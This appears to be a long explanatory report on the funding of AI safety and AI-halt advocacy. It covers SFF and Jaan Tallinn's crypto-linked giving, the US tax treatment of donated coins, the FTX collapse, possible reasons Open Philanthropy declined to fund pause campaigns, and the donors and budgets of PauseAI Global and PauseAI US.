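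Almost all of MIRI's money came from the freedom recommenders, who gave it $1,561,000, compared with $46,000 from the main track. Two of the six main-track recommenders were Soares, MIRI's president, and Malo Bourgon, its chief executive. SFF's 2021 rules barred people from funding an organisation where they had a conflict of interest, and if the same rule applied in 2025, only four main-track recommenders could have supported MIRI. Even so, those four were evidently much less enthusiastic about MIRI than the freedom recommenders were. A process that required broad agreement would probably have given MIRI far less.

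SFF has since added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment, according to *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. The grant directory Granted AI lists $14 million to $28 million for the 2026 main round and says that more than 95 percent of applicants get the speculation grant they need to enter it.

### What a gift of coins costs an American donor

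Tallinn's reason for giving coins applies to American donors too, and they may also get a tax deduction. Suppose a donor bought coins years ago for almost nothing, and they are now worth $1 million. The donor has another $5 million of ordinary income this year and itemises deductions. The figures below cover federal tax only.

A donor who sells the coins pays a 20 percent tax on the long-term gain plus a 3.8 percent tax on investment income. The two taxes total $238,000 and leave $762,000, which is what the donor gives up by donating the coins instead, before any saving from a deduction.

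If the donor gives the coins to a public charity under section 501(c)(3), nobody pays the $238,000. The donor can also deduct their full market value, though Congress made this deduction less generous from 2026 in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Donors who itemise can now deduct only the part of their giving that exceeds 0.5 percent of their income, which here removes $25,000. Those in the top tax bracket also save at most 35 cents per dollar deducted, where they used to save 37. The net cost is therefore

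$762,000 − 35% × ($1,000,000 − $25,000) = $420,750.

Under the 2025 rules it would have been $392,000.

If the donor gives the coins to a 501(c)(4), the donor again owes no capital gains tax, and the recipient can normally sell them tax-free. But the donor gets no deduction, so the gift costs the full $762,000. The table also shows the result if the donor sells the coins first and gives away the remaining cash.

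| What the donor does | Recipient gets | Net cost to donor | Cost per dollar received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells and keeps the money | $0 | $0 (keeps $762,000) | – |
| Gives coins to a 501(c)(3) public charity | $1,000,000 | $420,750 | $0.42 |
| Sells, then gives cash to a 501(c)(3) public charity | $762,000 | $505,800 | $0.66 |
| Gives coins to a 501(c)(4) | $1,000,000 | $762,000 | $0.76 |
| Sells, then gives cash to a 501(c)(4) | $762,000 | $762,000 | $1.00 |

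Giving the same coins to a body that can lobby without limit costs the donor $341,250 more than giving them to a charity. The 2026 changes narrowed this gap slightly by making gifts to charities more expensive while leaving gifts to 501(c)(4)s unchanged. A donor who cares mainly about lobbying may still think the extra cost worthwhile, since a large public charity can spend only a small share of the gift on lobbying.

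Some donors would benefit less from the deduction. A donor who gives coins to a public charity can deduct at most 30 percent of their income in one year and has five more years to deduct the rest. Someone with a fortune in coins but little income might never use the full deduction. A donor who gives coins to a private foundation can generally deduct only what the coins originally cost, which in this example is almost nothing.

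### Dependence on coin prices

FLI received its Shiba Inu coins near the top of the market and sold them. By the end of June 2021, the coin's price had fallen more than two-thirds from its May peak. FLI faced most of its risk at the start, because its budget no longer depended on the coin's price after the sale.

Tallinn kept his coins, so his giving moved with the market. In 2020 he made a five-year pledge that linked his donations to the price of ether. Tallinn (2025), in *Jaan Tallinn’s 2024 philanthropy overview*, explains that his minimum for 2024 was 20,000 times the lowest price of ether that year. The low was $2,100, so he owed $42 million, and he gave $51 million in grants. The same formula gives about $14 million for 2021, when the low was roughly $700. Using the lowest price protected Tallinn, because selling 20,000 ether on any day of the year would have covered the pledge. But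 a crash lasting only a few days could also cut the minimum for the whole year.

The pledge ended with 2024. Tallinn promised at least $10 million to SFF's 2025 round, and the grants recommended in that round totaled more than three times that. He has said that cryptocurrency prices and the difficulty of selling some of his other investments limit SFF's grants.

### The collapse of FTX

For most of 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune looked likely to matter more to AI safety than Buterin's or Tallinn's. His exchange, FTX, launched a philanthropic arm called the Future Fund that February. The fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and possibly as much as $1 billion. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million across AI, biosecurity and other causes.

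None of the Future Fund's known large grants paid for a campaign to halt AI, in large part because MIRI had not yet turned to public campaigning and PauseAI did not exist. Bankman-Fried's companies also invested about $500 million in Anthropic, which builds frontier models, far more than the Future Fund gave to AI safety.

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the Future Fund's staff resigned, leaving many grantees without money they had expected. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. FTX's bankruptcy lawyers tried to recover donations to repay its customers, and Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to pay back about $26.8 million. The estate sold the Anthropic shares for roughly $1.3 billion, which also went to creditors.

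The FTX scandal damaged the reputation of effective altruism and of the AI safety groups close to it, including some that had taken no money from FTX. It also gave charities good reason to ask where a cryptocurrency donor's money came from and whether they might have to return it. Nobody has measured how much the scandal hurt later campaigns to halt AI development. After the Future Fund closed, Open Philanthropy was again by far the largest funder of AI safety, and groups it declined to support had few other sources of money.

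## Why the largest funder did not back a halt, 2023 to 2025

Open Philanthropy could have funded every halt campaign of these years with a small part of its budget. Forbes India reports that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna gave away more than $600 million in fiscal 2025, and that almost all their grants follow Open Philanthropy's recommendations. No campaign for a pause or a ban appears to have received any of this money. Open Philanthropy never published a reason, so any explanation has to rely on what its staff and donors said about related questions and what outsiders have inferred.

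### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy gave a good deal of money to AI policy work. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI and its likely course, received $19.8 million between February 2023 and April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* lists grants to three smaller policy organisations, and Good Ventures lists general support for GovAI, which studies how governments and companies should manage AI. Open Philanthropy's *Virtue AI NeurIPS Prizes* lists a grant to Global Shield, which urges governments to guard against global catastrophes.

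| Recipient | Amount | What the money supported |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | $19.8 million | Data and research on AI |
| GovAI | $3.0 million | Research and training in AI governance |
| Global Shield | $2.3 million | Policy advocacy on catastrophic risks |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | $1.5 million | A think tank's general costs |
| Safe AI Forum | $1.2 million | Work on AI policy |
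| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $0.8 million | Salaries, operations and researcher development |

Most of this is research, as it had been for years. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes funding for studies, scholarships, career advice, and training for governments and companies. But Open Philanthropy had no rule against advocacy. Besides Global Shield, it funded AI policy advocacy by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and by the economist Sam Hammond. Forbes India reports that Moskovitz and Tuna's AI giving includes policy advocacy "and even lobbying".

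The published grants do not rule out indirect support for a halt, which could have come through general-support grants or the almost $1.2 million that MIRI credits to Open Philanthropy in addition to its grants from 2016 to 2020. Moskovitz and Tuna may also have made personal gifts that do not appear in any database.

Before FLI campaigned for a pause, Open Philanthropy gave it five general-support grants totaling $726,000, none larger than $250,000. The last was in 2020. In 2021 Buterin donated cryptocurrency that left FLI with little need for more money, so the end of these grants is not evidence of how Open Philanthropy viewed the 2023 pause letter.

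In October 2026 Coefficient Giving, as the funder is now called, gave $22,732,096 in general support to Epoch AI, which does not lobby and takes no position on AI policy. The grant was about three times what MIRI expected to spend in all of 2025. It was also more than 110 times the size of a $200,000 grant to PauseAI US, an American organisation that campaigns for a pause, which FLI published in May 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *PauseAI US*, 2026).

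### What its staff said about refusals

In late 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy, gave the closest thing to an official explanation. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he complained of a growing number of misconceptions about what the organisation funded and why. He said it turned down the vast majority of opportunities, and that most of the guesses he had heard about particular refusals were wrong. Often, he said, his team thought the work was good but better suited to another funder.

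He also said that Open Philanthropy had put most of its money into training people and producing basic knowledge, and less into advocacy for specific measures, because it was very uncertain about how large the risks from AI were, which ones mattered most, when they might arrive and what would reduce them. This uncertainty would explain a preference for Epoch over PauseAI even if nobody at Open Philanthropy objected to a halt.

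Open Philanthropy's doubts about its own judgment do not fully explain why it did not back a halt, because a funder with such doubts can also spread its money across rival strategies. Muehlhauser said he wanted the field as a whole to do that, and he welcomed new donors whose priorities differed from his. Open Philanthropy had also backed hundreds of people who disagreed with it on fundamental points, including whether AI posed a catastrophic risk. A grant of a few hundred thousand dollars to a halt campaign would have been consistent with this record.

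The donor, Good Ventures, could decline grants that Open Philanthropy recommended. Muehlhauser pointed out that Open Philanthropy also advised more than 20 other philanthropists and had helped move tens of millions of dollars from them over the previous year. It could in principle have sent them proposals for halt advocacy that Good Ventures did not want. One critic replied that about 95 percent of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced still came from Good Ventures, so a refusal by Good Ventures was usually final. Muehlhauser denied this, especially for AI governance, but agreed that the other donors declined most of the proposals he sent them.

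### Whether its leaders wanted a pause

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who was then directing its AI strategy, wrote the fullest discussion of a pause by anyone senior there. In *We're not ready* (2023), he said, "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now". He estimated a 10 to 90 percent chance that AI with the wrong goals would end up running the world if developers built it soon and on roughly the current path. He was speaking for himself, not for Open Philanthropy.

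Karnofsky had in mind a stricter pause than the six months FLI proposed. Governments everywhere would halt work on making general-purpose AI more capable, on producing more of the chips that large training runs need, and on algorithms that would have the same effect. Developers could resume once it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would stop again before going beyond that point. He thought it plausible that the world should spend decades either paused or moving forward in small steps between pauses.

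But he doubted that campaigning would produce anything like this. He expected a campaign to achieve at most a "partial pause" full of gaps, and he was unsure whether that would be better than nothing. He had spent the previous months promoting responsible scaling policies instead. In these policies, an AI company commits to having certain protections in place before its models reach a given level of danger, and to pausing if it does not have them.

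Karnofsky argued for these policies largely because he thought they could win over people who would not support an immediate pause. Some of these people thought catastrophic risks were far-fetched, others expected safety research to keep up, and others cared most about keeping the United States ahead. He thought all of them could accept that a company should stop under certain conditions, and campaigners could then argue about the conditions. Company policies would also let people try out rules and correct them before governments wrote anything into law.

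The danger was that governments would treat companies' voluntary promises as a substitute for regulation. Karnofsky accepted that regulation was necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than the companies' own rules. He expected politicians who wanted stricter rules to treat the promises as a minimum. He left Open Philanthropy in 2024 to continue this work, as he explained in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*.

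Karnofsky's essay therefore shows a disagreement about means more than ends, and it does not justify giving halt advocacy no money. He said in a footnote that someone should be trying such advocacy, partly to find out how far campaigners could mobilise the public. A grantmaker who took that seriously could have paid for a small campaign as an experiment.

Others disagreed with the goal itself. In September 2023 the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruism, held a debate on whether to pause AI. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* warned of a considerable chance that a pause would become an indefinite ban in practice. It expressed sympathy for a brief pause and many other forms of regulation, but called for judging a long moratorium on its own merits.

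Supporters of a halt can answer that the risk calls for a long moratorium. How persuasive this is depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is and how much a delay would reduce that chance. At Karnofsky's odds, a delay of decades could be worth losing decades of medical and economic benefits. Someone who puts the risk at a fraction of a percent would see the same delay as an enormous waste. People also disagree about what research can achieve in the time available. In *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024), an individual donor thought it disturbingly likely that nobody would solve alignment before superintelligence arrived, and so was most optimistic about advocacy for regulation to pause or slow AI.

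Tuna's comments suggest that she wanted regulation but not necessarily a halt. In a late 2025 interview, she compared AI to nuclear energy, which she said had been "essentially regulated out of existence" in the United States because of early accidents. In her view, more thoughtful rules at the start might have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation. Because the interview came later, it is only indirect evidence of what she thought when PauseAI and ControlAI were starting out.

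### Fears about China and careless developers

Karnofsky's worry about a partial pause was largely about who would keep working. If only some countries stopped, many researchers would move to continue their work elsewhere. If the rules had loopholes and relied on developers' honesty, the people most concerned about safety would stop while the least concerned carried on, and safety research would fall further behind.

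He also described how a badly designed ban could speed AI up later. A government might ban very large training runs but let companies keep buying chips and improving their algorithms. When the ban ended, or someone found a method it did not cover, developers could use all those chips and algorithms at once. AI might then advance in a far larger jump than under normal development, and countries might race more intensely. The public might also conclude that the campaigners had raised a false alarm.

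A ban on chip production would close this gap, but it would be politically very difficult. A reader of the essay argued that a hardware ban lasting more than ten years would effectively dismantle companies like Nvidia and seriously damage TSMC, which makes most of the advanced chips. The reader thought the public might support a pause in a survey but would not accept the job losses and the fall in the stock market. Another reader suggested that combining a ban with monitoring built into chips could give existing manufacturers new products to sell.

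The worry about rivals is strongest when only one country halts. Scher and colleagues at MIRI themselves estimated that the United States would have only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Yet Karnofsky did not firmly oppose even this kind of pause. He thought a moratorium passed by Congress with broad public support would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first and no sign of progress abroad, because it would show other countries how seriously the United States took the danger. A pause by executive order that the next president would probably overturn seemed bad to him. He had little confidence in either judgment.

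Most halt campaigners reply that they want an international agreement for this reason. Sceptics compare this to nuclear disarmament, which would be excellent if every country disarmed at once, but each practical version seems likely to give someone an advantage. That is a reason to work out how to design and verify a treaty, and a foundation could fund such work without asking any country to stop alone. Open Philanthropy's grant to the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, partly served this purpose.

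Tuna also said that managing the risks would take coordination across companies and countries. Neither she nor Muehlhauser gave competition with China as a reason for refusing to back halt campaigns. Critics can only infer its influence on them from how common that argument was among people they worked with.

### The risk to moderate policy

Trevor Levin, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, argued more directly in 2024 that radical demands could damage moderate ones. Writing in a personal capacity in *tlevin's shortform*, he said that people in AI safety relied too much on the idea of the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians and the public take seriously. On the usual view, a radical demand widens this range and makes moderate proposals look reasonable.

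Levin thought it could also do the opposite, because policymakers have little time and rely on signs of credibility and consensus. One extreme proposal may lead them to dismiss everyone who seems to be on the same side, which he called "poisoning the well". His example was Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME, which said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Levin regularly heard people in policy circles mention bombing data centres. This sometimes made other proposals seem mild by comparison, but people often cited it as proof that those worried about AI were extreme or did not understand politics.

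Levin preferred small gains that later ones could build on. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to report to the government. Levin expected this requirement to create an office with legal authority and experienced staff, which a later government could expand more easily than it could start a new one. Even if dangerous AI was only five years away, he thought advocates would be better placed in 2029 if they won something in 2024 and again in 2026.

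President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, which weakened that example. A small gain can support later ones only if it survives a change of government, and executive action is especially easy to undo.

People with experience in Washington also disputed Levin's account of how politics works. One replied that Congress now passes very few bills, and that those it does pass tend to be large, such as the Affordable Care Act or the CHIPS Act, or huge packages of many small provisions. This favours groups with a big proposal ready. Another had asked some 20 to 40 policymakers what annoyed them in meetings, and none complained of radical ideas. In this respondent's view, the people who made policymakers less receptive to other advocates were more often uninformed, rude or unable to say what they wanted a politician to do.

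Levin accepted that competence mattered, but argued that larger demands require more of it. Someone proposing a new agency to license training runs has far more to explain than someone proposing a change to an existing export law. He admitted that he knew of little systematic evidence on either side. He was unsure whether FLI's pause letter had done good or harm, and he credited both FLI and more moderate groups with a part in the European Union's AI Act.

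Muehlhauser attributed most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people working for years behind the scenes, rather than to "splashy public communications". His examples included export controls on chips, companies' scaling policies and the network of government AI safety institutes. He conceded that many of these people had first become interested through published writing about AI risk, and that public argument might be necessary, though far from sufficient.

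The two sides partly disagree about what counts as progress. Someone who thinks only a halt would prevent a catastrophe is not much reassured by a network of institutes. Some critics also argue that moderate campaigns have a hidden drawback, because a bill that requires safety reports can lead politicians to think such reports would nearly solve the problem. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's lobbying plan, rejects the concern with respectability altogether. He thinks most politicians have failed to act on superintelligence because nobody has told them about it, not because they refused. He made this argument after the years in question and has a stake in the outcome, but a funder could have tested his claim cheaply in 2023.

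### Caution after FTX

The collapse of FTX affected Open Philanthropy's budget before any halt campaign could have asked for money. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy partly froze new commitments to work on the long-term future because more projects now depended on it for funding. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, announced that the freeze had ended but that projects would have to meet a higher standard. This could explain some refusals in 2023, but it explains less about later years, since Open Philanthropy said in its review of 2023 that it was expanding its work on global catastrophic risks.

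The press also became more hostile. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies, and presented them as a network that might serve the interests of leading AI companies. An Open Philanthropy staff member later said that an increasingly adversarial environment limited how open the organisation could be without harming the groups it worked with. A funder under such scrutiny has reason to avoid funding protests outside AI companies' offices, but this is an inference from Open Philanthropy's situation.

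In 2024, Good Ventures withdrew from several areas of work that made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving. It said that working on too many causes had stretched it too thin, and that it wanted to concentrate on strategies its leaders had time for and felt more confident in. By default, it would not take on new causes in the near term. Good Ventures made the decision, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and it was "not reflective of the value of their work".

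In public discussion at the time, Moskovitz called "PR risk" an unnecessarily narrow way to think about the decision, because he was also short of energy, attention and political influence, and found dealing with controversy stressful. He had learned that critics would hold him responsible even for things his money had not directly paid for. Many people in San Francisco, for example, blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but he had made a grant in 2019 to a group that later backed Boudin, and a public clarification did little to change people's minds.

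That experience also led him to reject a workaround he had once suggested, which was to give a large sum to an independent body that could fund unusual projects at its own discretion. His team persuaded him that the public would still hold him responsible for whatever that body funded. A donor who believes this cannot safely support a protest group through an intermediary.

The areas that grantees and staff identified as dropped included the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates and the moral status of digital minds, but not halt advocacy. Moskovitz worried that work on digital minds would make concern about AI look like a fear of conscious robots, when catastrophe could happen in many other ways. He might have had a similar worry about halt campaigns, but he did not say so.

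Timing is another problem for this explanation. Open Philanthropy was already staying out of halt advocacy in 2023, so the 2024 decision can explain at most why it did not start later. In October 2025 Good Ventures became open again to funding work on digital minds and more right-of-centre AI policy work. Muehlhauser had also described it as one of the most open and flexible AI funders among those his organisation advised. There is good evidence that concern for reputation shaped Moskovitz's giving in general, but nobody has connected it to a particular refusal to fund a halt campaign.

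### Limits on foundation lobbying

The OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles* describe Good Ventures as a private foundation, so the tax on foundation lobbying applies to it. Despite the tax, it could still give general support to charities such as MIRI and pay for treaty research, books or public education.

A private foundation that funds a foreign organisation without American charity status must either establish that the organisation is equivalent to a public charity or supervise how the money is spent and forbid its use for lobbying. These rules would have complicated a grant to PauseAI's Dutch foundation, but large foundations deal with them routinely, and Open Philanthropy supported the Simon Institute in Geneva.

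The rules on grants to a 501(c)(4) would have complicated support for ControlAI's American arm, but Moskovitz could have given it his own money, though without a tax deduction. Forbes India put his personal fortune at about $11 billion in late 2025, not counting roughly $10 billion in Good Ventures and additional money in donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose donors recommend grants). He was also active in national politics in 2024, and gifts to candidates and campaigns aren't deductible either.

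The law may have added some work and pushed money towards research, which foundations can support most easily. But it cannot explain why MIRI received no general support as a campaigner, or why Moskovitz did not give personally in these years.

### Doubts about the campaigners

Open Philanthropy may have thought that the groups asking for a halt were not good enough to fund. In 2024 it invited applications for AI governance work. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* lists criteria that included an applicant's track record and strategic judgment, how the work would reduce risk, what harm it might do, and its cost-effectiveness. New campaign groups run largely by volunteers would have scored badly on several of these.

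The invitation's subjects also suited researchers better than activists. They were technical governance, policy development, company policy, international governance, law and strategic analysis. Coefficient Giving describes policy development as developing proposals detailed enough for policymakers to debate and carry out, which would cover a draft treaty but not a protest. Established organisations could apply for general support, so the invitation did not formally exclude campaigners.

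An Open Philanthropy staff member had a mixed opinion of PauseAI, and stressed that it was personal. The staff member approved of a protest where activists gave Meta employees copies of a research paper on releasing AI models openly, and thought it useful to tell people that AI could be catastrophic, but said the activists sometimes overstated or simplified their claims. The staff member considered calling specifically for a pause complicated, because the public seemed to support one but the experts whom politicians consult might react badly. The staff member also praised FLI's work in Europe, where the pause letter had started a public conversation that helped quieter groups talk to officials.

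These are ordinary reasons for a grantmaker to hesitate, but Open Philanthropy had funded other groups despite similar concerns. It first funded MIRI in 2016 despite poor reviews of its research and worries about its undiplomatic manner. It gave Epoch AI $1.96 million in June 2022, within months of Epoch's founding. So being new or undiplomatic did not disqualify an applicant that it otherwise found promising. If Open Philanthropy disliked the existing halt groups, it could also have helped to start one it preferred, as it often did in other parts of AI safety. Ten groups with somewhat different demands might have achieved more than a single group.

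Some critics blame how grantmakers judge applications. A former head of an AI policy advocacy group estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and that grantmaking teams had about four people with an academic style of thinking for every political advocate. He argued that grantmakers without written scoring rules tend to choose the kind of work they understand. He wanted funders to say in advance how many meetings with officials, or changes to bills, each grant should produce. His figures depend on how he classified people from their published careers, and he had an obvious interest in more money for advocacy. Still, Open Philanthropy's grants fit the pattern he describes fairly well.

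Open Philanthropy generally did not publish its refusals, so outsiders cannot tell whether its staff examined a halt campaign and found it weak, or never seriously considered one.

### Ties to AI companies

Many supporters of a halt suspect a conflict of interest. In 2017 Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. In 2021 Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. A legal halt to frontier AI development would have threatened the value of that investment.

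In early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle. By mid-November it was worth an estimated $500 million. They owned no stake in OpenAI. Tuna told Forbes India that they wanted to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest" and to put any large return back into philanthropy. The transfer removed the prospect of personal profit, but Moskovitz had held the shares during most of the period when Open Philanthropy stayed out of halt advocacy, and a rise in Anthropic's value would still give him more to donate.

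Jaan Tallinn kept funding halt advocacy even though he held Anthropic shares. He had led the same funding round, so he had the same kind of interest in the company's success. He remained on FLI's board while it organised both of its public appeals, and in 2025 his money backed SFF's pledge of $1.6 million to MIRI.

The stake was also a small part of Moskovitz's wealth. At $500 million, it equalled about 2 percent of the $21 billion that he and Good Ventures held together. That makes it a weak financial motive for a couple who say they want to give away nearly all of their fortune.

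This comparison is limited because it involves only two donors, who differ in much besides their attitude to a halt. Tallinn also lets outside recommenders steer much of his money, including the pledge to MIRI. Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million in early 2026, about a year after he moved the shares. That timing fits the conflict-of-interest explanation, but AI capabilities and MIRI's plans had also changed a great deal by then, and one gift is not enough to tell which of these causes led to it.

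The influence of personal ties is harder to test. People who know and respect a company's founders may trust its promises more than strangers would, for reasons unrelated to money. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and disclosed at the top of his essay that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Her brother Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI's research in 2016. Tallinn had invested in Anthropic but had no family connection to its leaders.

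Karnofsky's essay can support either reading. He favoured a worldwide pause that would have stopped Anthropic's main business, which someone protecting his wife's shares would be unlikely to do. But he spent his time on a measure that Anthropic had adopted a month before the essay, and he joined the company in early 2025.

Muehlhauser rejected the idea that Open Philanthropy was lenient towards AI companies. He said that frontier developers were creating enormous risks, that their precautions were inadequate, and that people should criticise reckless behaviour more often. Organisations he had helped to fund regularly supported policies that nearly every frontier company seemed to oppose. Their support for these policies is good evidence against a general policy of protecting the companies, but it does not show how Open Philanthropy would have treated a strong proposal for a halt, because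 a company can tolerate regulation it dislikes much more easily than a ban on its main product.

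## PauseAI's donors, 2023 to 2026

PauseAI spent its first two years as a volunteer network with very little money, and since September 2025 it has relied mainly on funding from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), FLI's March 2023 open letter inspired the group's name, and its first protest was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

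### Two organisations with almost the same name

PauseAI Global, the Dutch foundation, coordinates national groups in more than 15 countries. PauseAI US is a separate organisation. According to PauseAI, PauseAI US was registered in California on 24 January 2024, about three weeks before the Dutch foundation was created. Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US and runs it. She has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and previously worked on wild animal welfare at a think tank.

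PauseAI Global and PauseAI US raise money separately. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes the other national groups as a federation whose members receive start-up funding from PauseAI Global. Global licenses its name to them and can withdraw the licence. It has no such control over PauseAI US, which cooperates with the other groups only informally. Donors and journalists often confuse Global with PauseAI US, so one's actions can affect the other's fundraising.

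### PauseAI Global's donor list

On 2 December 2025 PauseAI Global published a list of its donors since 2023, who had given about €715,000 in total (roughly $830,000 at the time). The list names Greg Colbourn, who founded a hostel for effective altruists in the English town of Blackpool, and Conjointly, a market research company. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave very little.

| Donor | Amount | Share of total | Share excluding FLI |
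|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | €422,961 | 59% | – |
| Greg Colbourn | €95,000 | 13% | 33% |
| Conjointly | €83,000 | 12% | 28% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | €9,463 | 1% | 3% |
| Everyone else | about €105,000 | 15% | 36% |

PauseAI Global raised about €292,000 from donors other than FLI, which is at most about €125,000 a year before FLI's money arrived in September 2025. Colbourn and Conjointly supplied three-fifths of the €292,000, so PauseAI Global depended on a few donors well before FLI became the largest. Members of the public contributed mainly by volunteering.

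More than half of PauseAI Global's income probably came from the sale of meme coins, because FLI is funded largely by Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift. Buterin did not choose to fund PauseAI, however. The sum FLI gave was about 1 percent of its 2025 spending.

### What FLI's money paid for

PauseAI announced FLI's funding in September 2025, when it had more than 600 members and groups in 13 countries. It advertised four paid jobs: a policy director, a community manager, and leaders for the British and French groups. It also planned more advertising and more training conferences for volunteers.

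In December Maxime Fournes, a former machine learning engineer who had led the French group, became chief executive. Meindertsma stayed on the board. PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* also announced a Christmas appeal, in which supporters promised to match donations up to a target of €21,000, about 5 percent of what FLI had given. The money was for volunteer stipends and "microgrants" that cover costs such as printing flyers.

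Some supporters paid for particular events. Didier Coeurnelle, a volunteer who attended the first training conference in London, started and funded the next one, in Brussels.

By June 2026 PauseAI Global was warning that its money would last only until October. It said it had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, about what MIRI expected to spend each month in 2025. It needed $300,000 a year to keep its executive team and hold two conferences. With $1 million it would hire regional organisers, a policy director and a fundraiser, and with $3.5 million it would also run paid campaigns and post senior lobbyists to places such as Britain and the European Union.

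Even the lowest of these budgets was about twice what PauseAI Global had raised each year without FLI. FLI's money had allowed a volunteer network to hire staff, and the earlier donors could not have covered their pay. Dutch charity status also makes it hard to save for bad years. PauseAI says the foundation holds no more capital than it reasonably needs to continue its planned activities, so it could not have built up a reserve like the one MIRI relied on during its change of strategy.

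PauseAI UK was the first group to have funding trouble. Its staff and activities cost about £100,000 a year, nearly as much as PauseAI Global's annual income before FLI's grant. Global had paid for everything but could promise money only until the end of June 2026. After appealing for donations, PauseAI UK reported raising about £5,000, enough for less than three weeks. The French group did better, with its own paid staff and more than a hundred paying members, and PauseAI Global called it the first group to support itself.

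### How PauseAI US raised its money

Elmore began as an individual organiser. She says she could leave her job because donors gave her about $400 to $10,000 each. They were people from Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and they did not need a tax deduction. She also received a grant as an individual from Lightspeed, a programme that promised applicants a fast decision.

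Foundations were harder to approach because PauseAI US did not yet have its own charitable status. Manifund became its fiscal sponsor, a charity that accepts gifts for a project without tax-exempt status. In late 2024 Elmore was still waiting for the paperwork, which she said could take more than a year and a half. She was also the organisation's only fundraiser.

SFF gave PauseAI US some speculation grants but nothing in its main 2024 round, which left the group short of cash. PauseAI US also received $100,000 through Manifund. That winter Elmore asked EA Forum readers to choose PauseAI US in their annual vote on how to divide a donation fund. The group narrowly missed a share, but some readers donated separately after following the discussion.

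In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore set out a PauseAI US budget of $440,000 for a staff of three and a fundraising goal of $1 million for 2026. Her funders by then included the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). She argued that her income was more varied than that of most effective altruist charities, which she said got all their money from Open Philanthropy or one other fund. But FLI's later $200,000 grant was 45 percent of that budget, so PauseAI US also relied heavily on one donor. FLI said the grant was for raising public awareness and building community engagement.

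Elmore has said that political reasons kept Open Philanthropy from funding her, and that in 2023 it declined to explore a pause as either a policy or a subject for advocacy. She later accused it of lying to her about its reasons to serve Anthropic's interests. She gave no evidence for this, and Muehlhauser has rejected most outside guesses about why Open Philanthropy refuses grants. Her account does at least show that Open Philanthropy considered pause advocacy early on and turned it down.

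US tax law affects PauseAI US more than most AI safety groups because it exists partly to lobby. Elmore planned a 501(c)(3) that would choose the expenditure test, alongside a 501(c)(4) called PauseAI US Action Fund. If the charity spent all of its $440,000 on exempt purposes, it could spend $88,000 on lobbying, and only $22,000 of that on appeals to the general public. PauseAI US has hired a full-time lobbyist, whose salary could use up much of the allowance. Volunteers' unpaid time doesn't count toward the limit, so a group whose supporters write to Congress can lobby much more than you would expect from its budget.

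### Why one donor chose PauseAI US

An individual donor who gave mainly to PauseAI US in 2024, and a smaller amount to PauseAI Global, published new reasons for doing so at the end of 2025. The donor put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 50 percent and did not expect any plan to reduce it much. The donor thought a global ban on unsafe AI was also unlikely to work but slightly less bad than the alternatives, and admitted to having no strong argument for this ranking.

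The donor had several practical reasons to favour PauseAI US. It organised protests, which the donor thought someone should do. It also ran letter-writing campaigns, including one against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and the donor suspected these might be its most valuable work. Its lobbyist was less experienced than some others but talked openly about extinction, which made the lobbyist's work easier for an outsider to judge. The donor gave little weight to other grantmakers' opinions because the donor believed that a large minority of people in AI safety were making things worse.

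Tax also affected the donor's decision, because most of their charitable money was in a donor-advised fund, which could not give to political groups. The fund could give to PauseAI US, which was a charity, but not to ControlAI, the donor's tentative favourite among the ineligible organisations.

Donors who disagree about the risk, or think a halt would do harm, have little reason to accept this argument. It also depends heavily on PauseAI US being underfunded. If the organisation had the $1 million it wanted, the next donation would probably achieve less. The donor made this assessment before the events of 2026, which made the organisation harder to defend.

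### Whether protest works

The usual objection to funding PauseAI is the lack of good evidence that protests of its size change policy. The donor reviewed the research in 2025 and became fairly confident that peaceful protests help. But the best studies were of nationwide protests, and the donor found no comparable studies of small ones. Research on disruptive protests had mixed results.

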